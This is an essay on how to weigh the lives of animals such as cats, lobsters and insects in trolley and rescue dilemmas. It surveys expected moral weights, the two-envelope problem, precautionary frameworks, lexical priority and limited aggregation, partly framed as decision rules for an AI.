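In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but people may sacrifice an animal if other people or animals gain more than it loses. So the player may kill the cat only if the five lobsters together would lose more than the cat. A weighted count makes the same comparison, but it would require the player to pull the lever in that case, not just permit it.

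In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the book, Nozick calls the position "too minimal". It would forbid causing a person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. It could also make animals too subordinate. If people always gained more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost, they could sacrifice animals almost without limit. He concludes that utilitarianism is inadequate even for animals but doesn't say what should replace it.

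Utilitarians can explain part of the difference between people and animals with a single moral theory. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* points out that even a painless murder frightens people who hear of it and makes them trust one another less. Cats don't hear about the killing of other cats in this way. Sebo (2022), in *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans*, similarly suggests that one set of norms covers all sentient beings in theory, while different sets can apply to different groups in practice.

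Kagan thinks that animals have rights, but weaker ones than people have. The capacities that might justify rights, such as agency, come in degrees, and many animals have them to some extent. He also thinks that enough good can justify overriding a right, and that less good should be required when the victim's status is lower. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that killing a person is permissible only if others gain at least 1,000 times what the victim loses, and that a person loses 100 times as much as a fish by dying. If the same threshold protected fish, it would be wrong to kill a fish to save someone's life. Kagan finds this absurd, so he would set a lower threshold for the fish.

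Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that every "subject of a life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory and some sense of its future, has the same inherent value and an equal right not to be harmed merely because the total result would be better. He was confident that this covered mammals at least a year old, so an adult cat is included, but a lobster may well not be.

Although Regan argues for equal rights, he doesn't call for equal treatment in every emergency. In his best-known example, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Regan would throw the dog overboard, because he thinks death would harm the dog less than it would harm any of the people, and he would sacrifice a million dogs for the same reason. He thinks the many should take precedence over the few only when everyone faces a comparable harm, so he would reject adding up the lobsters'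 smaller losses to outweigh the cat's.

### Swapping the tracks

In Agarwal's original layout, a weighted count and a constraint against killing can both lead a player to leave the lever alone. They lead to different choices once the cat and the lobsters swap places. The table again gives a lobster a twentieth of a cat's moral weight.

| Policy | Lobsters ahead, cat on the side track | Cat ahead, lobsters on the side track |
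|---|---|---|
| Head count | Pull: save the lobsters | Do not pull: save the lobsters |
| Weighted count | Do not pull: save the cat | Pull: save the cat |
| Constraint against killing any sentient animal | Do not pull: the lobsters die | Do not pull: the cat dies |

Each policy gives a different pair of answers, but constraints that give way when enough is at stake are harder to detect. Let *w* be a lobster's weight, with the cat at 1, and suppose that killing is permissible only if the gain is more than *T* times the loss. The player may then pull the lever

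- in the original layout, if 5*w* > *T*;
- in the swapped layout, if 1 > 5*w* × *T*.

With *T* at 10, she should do nothing in either layout if *w* is anywhere from 1/50 to 2. So she could refuse both times whether she thinks a lobster is worth a fiftieth of a cat or two cats. We could learn more about her weights from her choice in the restaurant fire, because that case involves no killing.

A constraint like Kagan's can also lead to the same choices as a weighted count. Suppose the threshold is 10 for killing a cat but only 2 for killing a lobster, and a lobster again has a twentieth of a cat's weight. In the original layout, the gain from killing the cat would be only a quarter of the loss, so the player leaves the lever alone. In the swapped layout, the gain from killing the five lobsters would be four times the loss, so she may pull it. Putting five cats in the trolley's path and one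 on the side track would distinguish the two policies. The gain would then be five times the loss, so a weighted count would favor pulling the lever, but the constraint would forbid it because the threshold for killing a cat is 10.

A player who turns the trolley onto one person to save five in the ordinary trolley problem evidently thinks that saving five equals can justify killing one. If she then refuses to kill a cat to save five lobsters, a rule against killing can't be her whole reason, unless she thinks that cats deserve more protection than people. She probably thinks that a lobster counts for less than a cat.

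## Choosing when the weights are uncertain

Nobody knows how much a lobster counts relative to a cat, and Rethink Priorities' figures for similar animals have very wide intervals. An AI with a trolley approaching still has to choose. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possibility by its probability and add up the results. For moral weights, this gives

expected weight = probability of sentience × weight if sentient.

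An animal that feels nothing has a weight of zero. Suppose there is a 40% chance that lobsters are sentient, and a sentient lobster would have a quarter of a cat's weight. If the cat is certainly sentient and has a weight of 1, each lobster has an expected weight of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The AI should then save the cat over five lobsters, which have a total expected weight of 0.5, but should save eleven lobsters over the cat.

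In 2018 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a person's, and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. The chicken's expected weight is then 0.5% of a person's. At that weight, a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that helps 1,000 people, if each chicken is helped as much as each person, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens is worse.

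This method avoids the jump from zero to one that a threshold for sentience creates, because each new piece of evidence changes an animal's weight only a little. It also requires means rather than medians, since an expected value is a mean. Using Rethink Priorities' means favors the lobsters.

A common argument for using expected values, that they give the best results over many independent bets, is weak here because these bets are not independent. An AI that saves lobsters from a thousand trolleys relies on the same guess about lobsters each time, so if lobsters feel nothing, it makes the same mistake a thousand times.

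### Tiny probabilities

Suppose a designer is almost certain that a lobster has a twentieth of a cat's moral weight, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a theory on which it has the weight of ten million cats. If a cat counts as 1, the unlikely theory adds 10 to the lobster's expected weight, for a total of about 10.05. An AI that goes by expected weight should then let ten cats die to save one lobster, because of a theory that its designer thinks is almost certainly false. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

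Some theories about brains produce such numbers. Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, considers the idea that many overlapping parts of a brain are conscious and that each counts separately. The number of parts could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so even a small probability for this idea could give one whale more expected weight than all living humans combined, which St. Jules calls absurd. Brian Tomasik, in Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, points out that if moral weight rose exponentially with neurons, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else (about 8,600 extra) would outweigh all of them together.

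The designer could tell the AI to ignore any theory with a probability below one in a million. But the result would depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. A theory with a probability of one in 100,000 is above the threshold, but if it is split into twenty equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in two million and the AI ignores them all. Another option is to cap the weights, for instance by assuming that no animal counts for more than a human. This deals with the case of a lobster that counts for as much as ten million cats, but it doesn't limit the number of organisms, so a tiny chance that bacteria matter could still dominate every total.

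Rethink Priorities treats a 1% chance of sentience as a minimum for lobsters' relatives. Even that chance is worth taking seriously, so lobsters don't raise this problem.

### The two-envelope problem

Expected weights have another problem, which arises even without tiny probabilities. It resembles an old puzzle in which you choose one of two sealed envelopes, knowing that one contains twice as much money as the other. If your envelope contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2. That averages 1.25*x*, so you should apparently switch. But you could have made the same argument if you had picked the other envelope.

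Derek Shiller (2024) explains one diagnosis of the error in the argument for switching in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*. Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. Switching gains you $10 if you have the $10 and loses you $10 if you have the $20, so the two cancel out. The argument for switching went wrong by treating *x*, the amount in your envelope, as fixed when it was $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

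Tomasik found the same pattern in moral weights, using a choice between helping two elephants and helping one human. It also arises with the cat and the lobsters. Suppose an AI gives a 50% probability to each of two views:

- On the steep view, a cat weighs as much as 100 lobsters.
- On the equal view, a cat weighs as much as one lobster.

If each lobster has a weight of 1, the cat's expected weight is 50% × 100 + 50% × 1 = 50.5. The five lobsters have a total weight of 5, so the AI should save the cat.

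If we set a cat's weight at 1, each lobster's expected weight is 50% × 0.01 + 50% × 1 = 0.505. Five lobsters have an expected weight of 2.525, so the AI should save the lobsters rather than the cat.

Both calculations use the same beliefs of the AI, and the arithmetic in both is correct. St. Jules traces the conflict to the fact that the average of a ratio is generally not the inverse of the average of the inverse ratio. Here, a cat is worth 50.5 lobsters on average, but a lobster is worth 0.505 of a cat on average, rather than 1/50.5, or about 0.02.

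The table shows how far ahead each side is.

| Unit | If the steep view is right | If the equal view is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lobster | Cat ahead by 95 | Lobsters ahead by 4 | Cat ahead by 45.5 |
| One cat | Cat ahead by 0.95 | Lobsters ahead by 4 | Lobsters ahead by 1.525 |

Using a lobster as the unit assumes that a lobster matters equally on both views, so a cat matters 100 times as much on the steep view as on the equal view. Using a cat as the unit assumes instead that a cat matters equally on both. Choosing a unit therefore means assuming something about how much is at stake if each view is right.

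Suppose a cat matters *k* times as much if the steep view is right as it does if the equal view is right. The AI should save the cat if 0.95*k* is greater than 4, or *k* is above about 4.2. The value of *k* is 100 in the lobster unit and 1 in the cat unit. The AI's stated beliefs don't include a value for *k* because they only compare cats with lobsters.

Shiller illustrates the missing information with two charities. If you think one does five times as much good as the other and then learn that the true ratio is ten to one, you can't tell from the ratio whether the better charity is better than you thought or the worse one is worse.

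### Human experience as the unit

St. Jules proposes measuring everything against human welfare. People know from their own experience how bad pain is, and he argues that learning more about its causes doesn't change that. For example, headaches didn't become less important when scientists revised their estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain from 100 billion to 86 billion. With lobsters, the uncertainty is about whether they have experiences like those people already care about, and how strongly. St. Jules treats this as a question of fact, so an ordinary expected value makes sense.

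A lobster would also make a poor unit because, if there is any chance that its weight is zero, a cat's expected weight measured in lobsters is infinite or undefined.

Shiller defends Rethink Priorities' estimates similarly. Every model in the project sets a human at 1 and nonexistence at 0, which gives the models a common scale, just as two shared temperatures are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Because the project assumes hedonism throughout, its models differ on how much animals feel but not on what is valuable.

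To decide the cat's case in human units, we also need to know which animal's weight is in doubt. If a cat has half a human's weight on both views, only the lobster's weight is in doubt, so *k* is 1 and the AI should save the lobsters. If a lobster has 1/200 of a human's weight on both views, only the cat's weight is in doubt. It is either half a human's weight or 1/200 of it, so *k* is 100 and the AI should save the cat.

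Scientists know much more about how cats resemble people than about how lobsters resemble people, so *k* is probably closer to 1, which favors the lobsters. But this result also depends on the generous assumption of a 50% chance that a lobster counts as much as a cat. Setting *k* to 1 favors the lobsters only if that chance is above about 19%.

Critics think that fixing the unit by human experience is arbitrary. In a comment under Shiller's post, one imagines humans meeting aliens of unknown brain size. Suppose a human rescuer thinks there is a 50% chance that an alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. If weight is proportional to neurons, the alien's expected weight is 3.025 humans, so the human should save an alien stranger over a human one. An alien rescuer with the same doubts about humans should save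 the human. The critic thinks this must be a mistake, because the two rescuers are in exactly the same position. The reply is that they have different evidence, since each knows what its own experiences are like but not the other's. That is fair, but it is still strange that each should value the other's species more.

Another commenter imagines someone who has forgotten what pleasure and pain feel like. With no reason to favor either species, this person would accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien. After feeling pain again and adopting human experience as the unit, they would pay two pennies to help the alien instead, predictably losing a penny overall. A defender replies that people never start from that position, because they have always had experiences. The defender adds that an AI might start there, and suggests that it use a method that doesn't need a common unit.

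St. Jules accepts that there is no single unit of value even for people. Someone might think it equally likely that a particular pain matters twice as much as a particular frustrated desire or half as much. Averaging the two possibilities makes each seem to matter 1.25 times as much as the other, depending on which one is used as the unit, so the same problem arises within a single human life.

### Doing without a common unit

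Tomasik agrees that expected values work when the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose happiness is the firing rate of certain neurons, and scientists know the human rate but not the elephant rate. If two elephants together are equally likely to have half as much happiness as one human or twice as much, their expected happiness is 1.25 times the human's, and helping them is better than helping the human.

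He thinks the method fails when people disagree about what matters, for example about whether a larger brain should count for more even if the two animals feel the same. Multiplying all of a moral view's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change which choices it favors, but it gives the view 1,000 times as much influence on an average. In Tomasik's case, multiplying the numbers of the view that favors the human by 1,000 makes the average favor helping the human, by 500.5 to 251.

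We can doubt whether a lobster feels pain, which is a question of fact, and whether the same pain matters less in a lobster, as Kagan thinks, which is a moral question. Studying lobsters more closely won't provide a scale for comparing Kagan's answer to the moral question with Singer's.

One way to create a scale is to assume that every view has the same amount at stake. Tomasik tries a "zero-one rule", which scores the worst outcome as 0 and the best as 1 on every view. If all six animals dying scores 0 and all six living scores 1, saving the cat scores 100/105 on the steep view and 1/6 on the equal view, an average of 0.56. Saving the lobsters averages 0.44, so the AI should save the cat.

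The result depends on which outcomes the scale includes. If it includes only the two outcomes the AI can bring about, the better rescue on each view scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the two tie. If the worst outcome also includes the deaths of 1,000 other cats, the rule favors saving the lobsters, even though those cats are in no danger. Tomasik doubts the rule too, and the philosopher William MacAskill has pointed out that it doesn't work for theories with no best or worst outcome.

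Karnofsky considered dividing resources instead. He noticed that chickens look important if the unit is human welfare, while humans dominate if it is chicken welfare. He found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it. A funder can avoid the choice by splitting its money between two budgets and counting animals in only one.

Tomasik's preferred solution is a moral parliament, in which each view has its own faction and the factions bargain. In a single choice between the cat and the five lobsters, two equally large factions would deadlock and might toss a coin. They can do better when there are several choices. Suppose one fire threatens a cat and two lobsters, another threatens a cat and fifty lobsters, and in each fire the AI can save either the cat or the lobsters. The stakes for each faction, measured in cats, are as follows.

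| Fire | Steep faction's loss if the lobsters are saved | Equal faction's loss if the cat is saved |
|---|---|---|
| One cat or two lobsters | 0.98 | 1 |
| One cat or fifty lobsters | 0.5 | 49 |

Both factions should prefer saving the cat from the smaller fire and the lobsters from the larger one over tossing a coin at each fire. Each faction gives up the rescue it cares less about, and nobody needs to compare the two factions' numbers. An AI that makes many rescues could use such a rule, though its designer would have to decide how many seats each view gets.

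Karnofsky suggests a similar principle for rare opportunities. In his example, a dollar spent on getting hens out of cages does as much expected good as improving five years of human life. A funder then finds a treatment that would improve two years of human life per dollar, about 1,000 times what the best ordinary human charities achieve. Under the expected-weight method, the funder would still choose the hens. Karnofsky finds it appealing to fund the treatment anyway, because it would do an extraordinary amount of good on one plausible view while giving up a modest amount of good on the other.

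### Precaution

Policymakers often have to protect animals without knowing how much they count. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) offers a framework that uses no moral weights. An animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people identify risks and design precautions. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends asking whether an animal meets this standard instead of whether it is sentient. Cats, lobsters and adult insects meet it. Nematodes and spiders do not, but Birch thinks scientists should investigate them further.

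Anyone whose decisions could make a sentience candidate suffer has a duty to consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to help judge this by asking whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. One proposal he offers for discussion is a ban on boiling live animals without stunning them first.

Stunning lobsters takes restaurants some money and effort, and a panel can judge that reasonable without knowing whether a lobster has a fifth or a fiftieth of a cat's weight. In Agarwal's case, protecting the lobsters means a cat dies, and the cat is also a sentience candidate. Birch's principles include no rule for weighing the lobsters against the cat. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues describe such frameworks as helping people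 decide when a risk is large enough to require action. Here there is a serious risk on both tracks, and the AI can remove only one.

Some people argue that if we can't learn from comparative psychology how much a cat and a lobster each have at stake, the cautious policy is simply to prevent the greater number of deaths. The same argument has appeared in the output of at least one language model.

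This argument would work if we had the same evidence about both animals. If we knew nothing that distinguished two species, each would be equally likely to have any given weight, so their expected weights would be equal and five of one would outweigh one of the other. But cats are almost certainly sentient, lobsters may not be, and a cat has thousands of times as many neurons. Not knowing the exact ratio of their weights therefore doesn't justify treating the weights as equal.

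Another problem with the argument is that it implies an AI should save two lobsters rather than a person, because comparative psychology hasn't established how a lobster's experiences compare with a human's either. A better version is that five lobsters outweigh a cat if each has an expected moral weight above a fifth of the cat's. That may be true, but it is a weighted count, which requires estimating how much a lobster matters relative to a cat.

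Caution could instead mean avoiding the worst mistake. Suppose the AI again gives equal chances to the steep and equal views. If value is measured in cats, wrongly saving the lobsters loses 0.95 under the steep view, and wrongly saving the cat loses 4 under the equal view, so the cautious choice is to save the lobsters. If value is measured in lobsters, those losses become 95 and 4, and the cautious choice is to save the cat. The two-envelope problem affects this rule too, because the choice depends on the unit.

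### Letting the range stand

A designer might tell the AI to act only when every reasonable weight leads to the same answer. This avoids the two-envelope problem, because the AI never averages across views, and the choice of unit doesn't change the answer within any one view.

Suppose the reasonable weights for a lobster run from a twentieth to a third of a cat's. The verdicts are then

- one or two lobsters: save the cat;
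- three to twenty lobsters: the weights don't all favor the same side;
- twenty-one or more lobsters: save the lobsters.

Agarwal's five lobsters fall in the middle group. A wider range of weights decides even fewer cases. Rethink Priorities' neuron model makes a pig equal to about 5,350 crayfish, while a model that gives all species the same welfare range makes it equal to one. If both are reasonable, the weights don't decide the choice for any number of crayfish between one and about 5,350. If the range includes the possibility that lobsters feel nothing, no number of lobsters is large enough for every weight to favor saving them.

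More research might narrow the range of weights but might not reduce it to a single number. Lohmar (2025) allows that one species' welfare range could be at least *N* times another's without being any exact number of times as large. In that case, a range of weights would be the most accurate description.

Some conclusions hold across a wide range of moral weights. Sebo (2022), in *Saving Animals, Saving Ourselves*, argues that different answers about welfare and moral status lead to radically different priorities, but that many animals count at least somewhat on any reasonable set of answers. That is enough to show that governments should consider animals when they make policy, but not enough to choose between two tracks in a trolley problem.

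The AI therefore needs a rule for the undecided cases, such as tossing a coin or leaving the lever alone. It can't treat them as ties. If five lobsters tied with a cat, a sixth would break the tie, but on the range above, the choice is undecided with either five or six.

This can lead the AI into a clear mistake. Suppose a burning restaurant has six lobsters in one room, a cat in another and five different lobsters in a third, and the AI can reach only one room. It sets off for the six lobsters. It is allowed to switch to the cat, because some weights in the range favor the cat and others favor the lobsters. For the same reason, it can then switch from the cat to the five lobsters. The AI ends up saving five lobsters when it could have saved six, which is worse on every weight in the range. Its designer could prevent this by making it remember the options it has passed up, or by having it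 always use one weight from the range, even though the evidence doesn't favor that weight over its neighbors.

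## Exchange rates when small animals are many

Even if a designer could settle on one weight for each species, any weight above zero has a consequence that many people reject. Enough lobsters outweigh a cat, and more of them outweigh a person. The problem is sharpest for insects, which are so numerous that even a very small weight can add up to a large total. Many people would accept each of these claims on its own:

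1. Every sentient animal has a weight above zero.
2. Weights add, so a thousand animals of one kind weigh a thousand times as much as one.
3. No number of insects outweighs a human life.

If insects are sentient, the three claims can't all be true. If a human's weight is 1 and an insect's is *w*, then *w* is greater than zero by the first claim, and *n* insects have a total weight of *n* × *w* by the second. That total is greater than 1 whenever *n* is greater than 1/*w*, so some number of insects outweighs a human, which contradicts the third claim. If *w* is a millionth, 1,000,001 insects are enough.

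Published weights give very different exchange rates between insects and people. By Rethink Priorities' median estimate, about 77 black soldier flies together have the welfare range of one person. If each fly has ten days left to live and the person has forty years, it takes the deaths of about 112,000 flies to match the person's loss. If weight is proportional to the number of neurons, one person weighs as much as 860,000 insects with 100,000 neurons each, or about 740 billion of them if weight is proportional to the square of that number.

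A policy that uses expected weights faces the conflict even if insects probably feel nothing, because a 1% chance of sentience is enough to keep *w* above zero.

### How many small animals there are

Budolfson and Spears use a popular estimate of ten quintillion insects (10^19), which also appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth Might Be Home to 20 Million Insect Species*. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) uses the same figure to show that insects could outweigh humanity even if each one counted for very little. If each insect can feel at least a millionth as much pleasure and pain as an average person, together they count for at least as much as ten trillion people, more than 1,200 times the human population.

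The popular figure of ten quintillion insects is probably too high. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues combined about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites. They also estimated ten quintillion, with a range from five to twenty, but for all soil arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. More than 95% of these are mites and springtails, which biologists don't class as insects. That leaves at most about half a quintillion insects in the soil, and animals living above ground add little. At a millionth of a person each, half a quintillion insects still count for as much as 500 billion people, about 60 times the human population.

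Nematodes are even more numerous. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther estimate in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* that surface soils contain 440 quintillion, or about 57 billion for every human (Nanyang Technological University, 2019). They based the estimate on several thousand samples from the top 15 centimeters of soil. Reducing Suffering's *How Many Wild Animals Are There* puts the total for all nematodes between 100 quintillion and 10,000 quintillion.

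The next table converts these numbers into equivalent numbers of people by neuron count, assuming that insects have 100,000 neurons each, nematodes have 300, and both are sentient.

| Animals | Number | Equal in people, if weight is proportional to neurons | Equal in people, if weight is proportional to neurons squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 0.5 quintillion | 580 billion | 680,000 |
| Nematodes | 440 quintillion | 1.5 trillion | 5,400 |

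So the choice of formula decides whether the world's nematodes count for far more than humanity or for less than a small town.

Ordinary decisions can affect large numbers of small animals, even though no AI will face a choice between humanity and all nematodes. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a square meter of topsoil contains tens of thousands of arthropods on average, so the ground under a 100-square-meter house holds a few million. If construction killed them all, and each had a millionth of a person's moral weight, building the house would be as bad as killing a few people.

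### The rebugnant conclusion

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) works out what classical utilitarianism implies about such numbers. The title is a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", an argument about which future populations would be best. The argument starts with one million people who each have a million units of pleasure. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, because there is almost twice as much pleasure and everyone is nearly as happy. Four million people with 999,998 units each seem better again. After 999,999 such steps, everyone has a single unit of pleasure and a barely good life, but the number of people has about 301,000 digits and their total pleasure is vastly greater than that of the original million. Most people don't think this last population is the best.

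Sebo replaces the people who have barely good lives with ants. Utilitarianism implies that, other things being equal, we should bring about an ant population instead of a human one if the ants would have more pleasure in total. He calls this the rebugnant conclusion, and he accepts it. Rejecting it would mean giving up one of three utilitarian claims: that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, that the best world has the largest total, or that we must bring about the best world. Sebo thinks giving up any of these would be worse than accepting the conclusion. He adds that people have a stake in finding it absurd and are bad at responding to large numbers.

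His conclusion is about creating animals, while a rescuer chooses between animals that already exist. Someone who sees no duty to create happy beings can reject his conclusion and still face the three conflicting claims when deciding whom to save from a burning building.

Sebo expects the conclusion to have less effect in practice. Many small animals produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, so their lives may contain more pain than pleasure. If an insect's remaining life would be bad on balance, saving it makes things worse for the insect, and a policy should count the rescue as a loss, not a gain.

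Sebo also argues that people should come first for now because the distant future depends on them. If humanity survives, it may one day be able to give good lives to vastly more beings than exist today, many of them very unlike humans. He acknowledges that this replaces one surprising conclusion with another. A person on the tracks would have priority over the ants partly because her species could later look after such beings, which is not why most people would save her.

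### Accepting a finite exchange rate

The simplest way to end the conflict is to give up the third claim. The resulting policy is consistent, and a machine could easily follow it, but it is hard to believe. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbor. If an ant has a millionth of a person's moral weight, the colony counts for as much as ten people, and the machine should kill your neighbor. They complain that Sebo never says in his later book what to do in such a case, but they take no position themselves on whether we should accept the conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it.

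Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, suggests that the conclusion may seem wrong only because the numbers are hard to grasp. That is a fair warning, but it isn't a reason to save the ants, because someone who can't imagine ten million ants has no reliable intuition for or against saving them.

A designer might instead keep the weights positive but make them so small that actual insect populations never outweigh a person. For half a quintillion insects to weigh less than one person, each would have to weigh less than two quintillionths of a person. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for a bee is about 35 quadrillion times that. The median could be far too high, but nothing known about bees suggests an error of that size, and the designer would have chosen the weight only for the result it produces.

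### Lexical priority

Another approach is to give up adding across species. Under lexical priority, no number of lower items outweighs one higher item, just as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. An AI could keep two totals for each option, one for people and one for animals, and compare the animal totals only when the totals for people are tied. Insects would still have some weight, but no number of them would outweigh a person.

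It is hard to decide where to put the division. Consider a chain of animals: human, chimpanzee, monkey, cat, hen, trout, lobster, bee. If 1,000 of each animal outweigh one of the animal before it, then 1,000 chimpanzees outweigh a human, a million monkeys do too, and so on down to 10^21 bees. That is more bees than have ever lived at one time, but the number is finite. If no number of bees can outweigh a human, at least one link in the chain must have no exchange rate. If that link is between hens and trout, one hen outweighs every trout in the world combined.

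Putting the break between humans and chimpanzees seems less arbitrary only because the species in between are extinct, which leaves a large gap in abilities. A line of mothers and daughters connects every living person to an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees, and each daughter was much like her mother. If the break fell anywhere along that line, one daughter would outweigh any number of individuals like her mother. A defender could say that the boundary is vague, like that of baldness. That would explain why the exact place is hard to find, but not how a series of small differences produces an infinite one.

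Lexical priority also leaves animals with almost nothing in practice. Lohmar points out that money can nearly always go to a charity that saves human lives. If no benefit to small animals can outweigh a human life, nobody should ever spend money on them. Even the minute it takes to let a trapped bee out of a room might be better spent, because enough saved minutes add up to significant help for a person. A machine would face the same problem with risk. If it gives lexical priority to people's chances of survival, it must let any number of cats burn to reduce someone's risk of death by one in a billion.

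### Diminishing value for added lives

A third possibility is that each additional life of the same kind adds less value than the one before. Suppose the value of all the lobsters in the world, measured in cats, is

50 × *N* / (*N* + 100),

where *N* is the number of lobsters. The total rises with *N* but never reaches 50, so no number of lobsters outweighs 50 cats. A similar formula for insects, with a limit below one human life, would satisfy the third claim.

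The problem is that the value of a rescue then depends on animals the rescue doesn't affect. If the five lobsters in front of the trolley are the only lobsters in existence, saving them is worth about 2.4 cats, and the player should pull the lever. If another million live in the sea, saving the same five is worth less than a ten-millionth of a cat. The five lose just as much by dying in either case. People have a reason to care more about the last members of a species because the species itself has value, but a policy can include that value separately.

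The formula could instead count only the lobsters at stake in each choice, but then the result depends on how the choices are grouped. Suppose two fires each threaten 100 lobsters and 20 cats, and a machine can save only one group per fire. Saving 100 lobsters counts as much as saving 25 cats, so the machine should save the lobsters both times. If a single fire threatens 200 lobsters and 40 cats, saving the lobsters counts only as much as saving 33 cats, so the machine should save the cats. The total numbers of lobsters and cats at risk are the same in both cases, and nothing about the animals justifies treating them differently. The reasons for using the formula therefore support this version poorly.

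### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers deny that enough small harms can always outweigh a large one, even when everyone involved is human. In a 1997 paper, Alastair Norcross asked whether a rescuer should save one person's life or relieve a very large number of people of mild headaches. Most people would save the life, however many headaches there are. Norcross disagreed, pointing out that people accept higher speed limits, which cause some deaths, to save many people a little time.

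Taurek refused to add losses at all, but that implies that a rescuer need not prefer preventing a billion cases of paralysis to preventing one death. Under limited aggregation, many smaller losses can outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. T. M. Scanlon proposed this idea of relevance in 1998. Paralysis is less bad than death but relevant to it, so a rescuer should prevent the paralysis rather than one death if there are enough cases. A headache isn't relevant to a death, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

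Alex Voorhoeve turned the idea into a definite rule in 2014:

1. For each person on one side, find the strongest claim on the other side.
2. Ignore the person's own claim if it is too weak to be relevant to that strongest competing claim.
3. Add up the claims that remain on each side, giving stronger claims more weight.
4. Help the side with the larger total.

Voorhoeve decides whether a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one by considering how much special concern people may have for themselves. You are permitted to save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, so losing your legs is relevant to a death. A sore throat is not relevant, because you are not permitted to cure your own rather than save the stranger.

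Eggel and Martin, in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, apply limited aggregation to humans and animals. They assume, mainly so that wildlife managers will accept their starting point, that an animal's interest counts for less than a similar human interest. They then sort interests into trivial and serious ones and add them up only within the same category:

- **Trivial against trivial.** Hikers in a forest startle deer and birds, which soon settle down again. The walk is usually permissible, but a walk by fewer than a dozen people that disturbs thousands of animals might not be.
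- **Serious human interests against trivial animal ones.** Farmers may chase playing wild piglets out of crops that they need to live on, no matter how many piglets there are.
- **Trivial human interests against serious animal ones.** Hunting foxes for fun is wrong, no matter how many people enjoy it.
- **Serious against serious.** People come first if the numbers are similar, for instance eight people and ten animals. Animals come first if they outnumber people by something like 1,000 to one.

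The last rule would change how governments respond to diseases that pass from animals to people. In 2020 Denmark culled millions of mink because they could catch and spread the virus that causes COVID-19. A related paper, *Limited aggregation and zoonotic disease outbreaks* (Eggel and Martin, 2022), argues that a cull is unjustified if the animals at risk greatly outnumber the people at risk, even if some people die without it. Neither paper sets exact numbers.

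Eggel and Martin object that other theories sort interests too crudely into trivial and serious ones, yet their own rule depends on much the same division. They also leave open the most important question for insects, which is whether an insect's death, though it may be a serious loss for the insect, is serious enough to be relevant to a person's death. If it is, some number of insects outweighs a person. Otherwise, their view protects the person as lexical priority does, but only in a direct choice between the person and the insects.

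The same question arises with the cat and the lobsters. If a lobster's death isn't relevant to a cat's, the machine should save the cat rather than any number of lobsters, as Otsuka's skeptic would. If it is relevant, the machine still needs a weight for each animal.

### A cycle of cats, lobsters and a person

Limited aggregation avoids the sharp break between neighbors that lexical priority requires, because each animal in the chain can be relevant to the next. But its choices can be cyclic. Suppose a human life has a weight of 1,000, a cat's life 12 and a lobster's life 0.3. Suppose also that a cat's death is relevant to a person's and a lobster's to a cat's, but a lobster's is not relevant to a person's.

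| Choice | Totals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One person or 100 cats | 1,000 against 1,200 | Save the cats |
| 100 cats or 5,000 lobsters | 1,200 against 1,500 | Save the lobsters |
| One person or 5,000 lobsters | 1,000 against nothing relevant | Save the person |

Fifty lobsters outweigh one cat, so 5,000 lobsters outweigh the 100 cats, which outweigh the person. Yet the person outweighs the 5,000 lobsters. An ordinary weighted count avoids this circle because the lobsters in the last row outweigh the person, 1,500 to 1,000.

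Eggel and Martin describe a similar cycle among human injuries. Preventing 1,000 broken legs is better than preventing one case of paralysis, and preventing a million migraines is better than preventing 1,000 broken legs, but preventing the paralysis is better than preventing the million migraines. They think David Lefkowitz solved the problem in 2008 with a model of overlapping "orbits", in which two harms are relevant to each other if they share an orbit. Paralysis and broken legs share one orbit, and broken legs and migraines share another, but no orbit contains both paralysis and migraines. Lefkowitz therefore expects preferences to be transitive only among harms in the same orbit.

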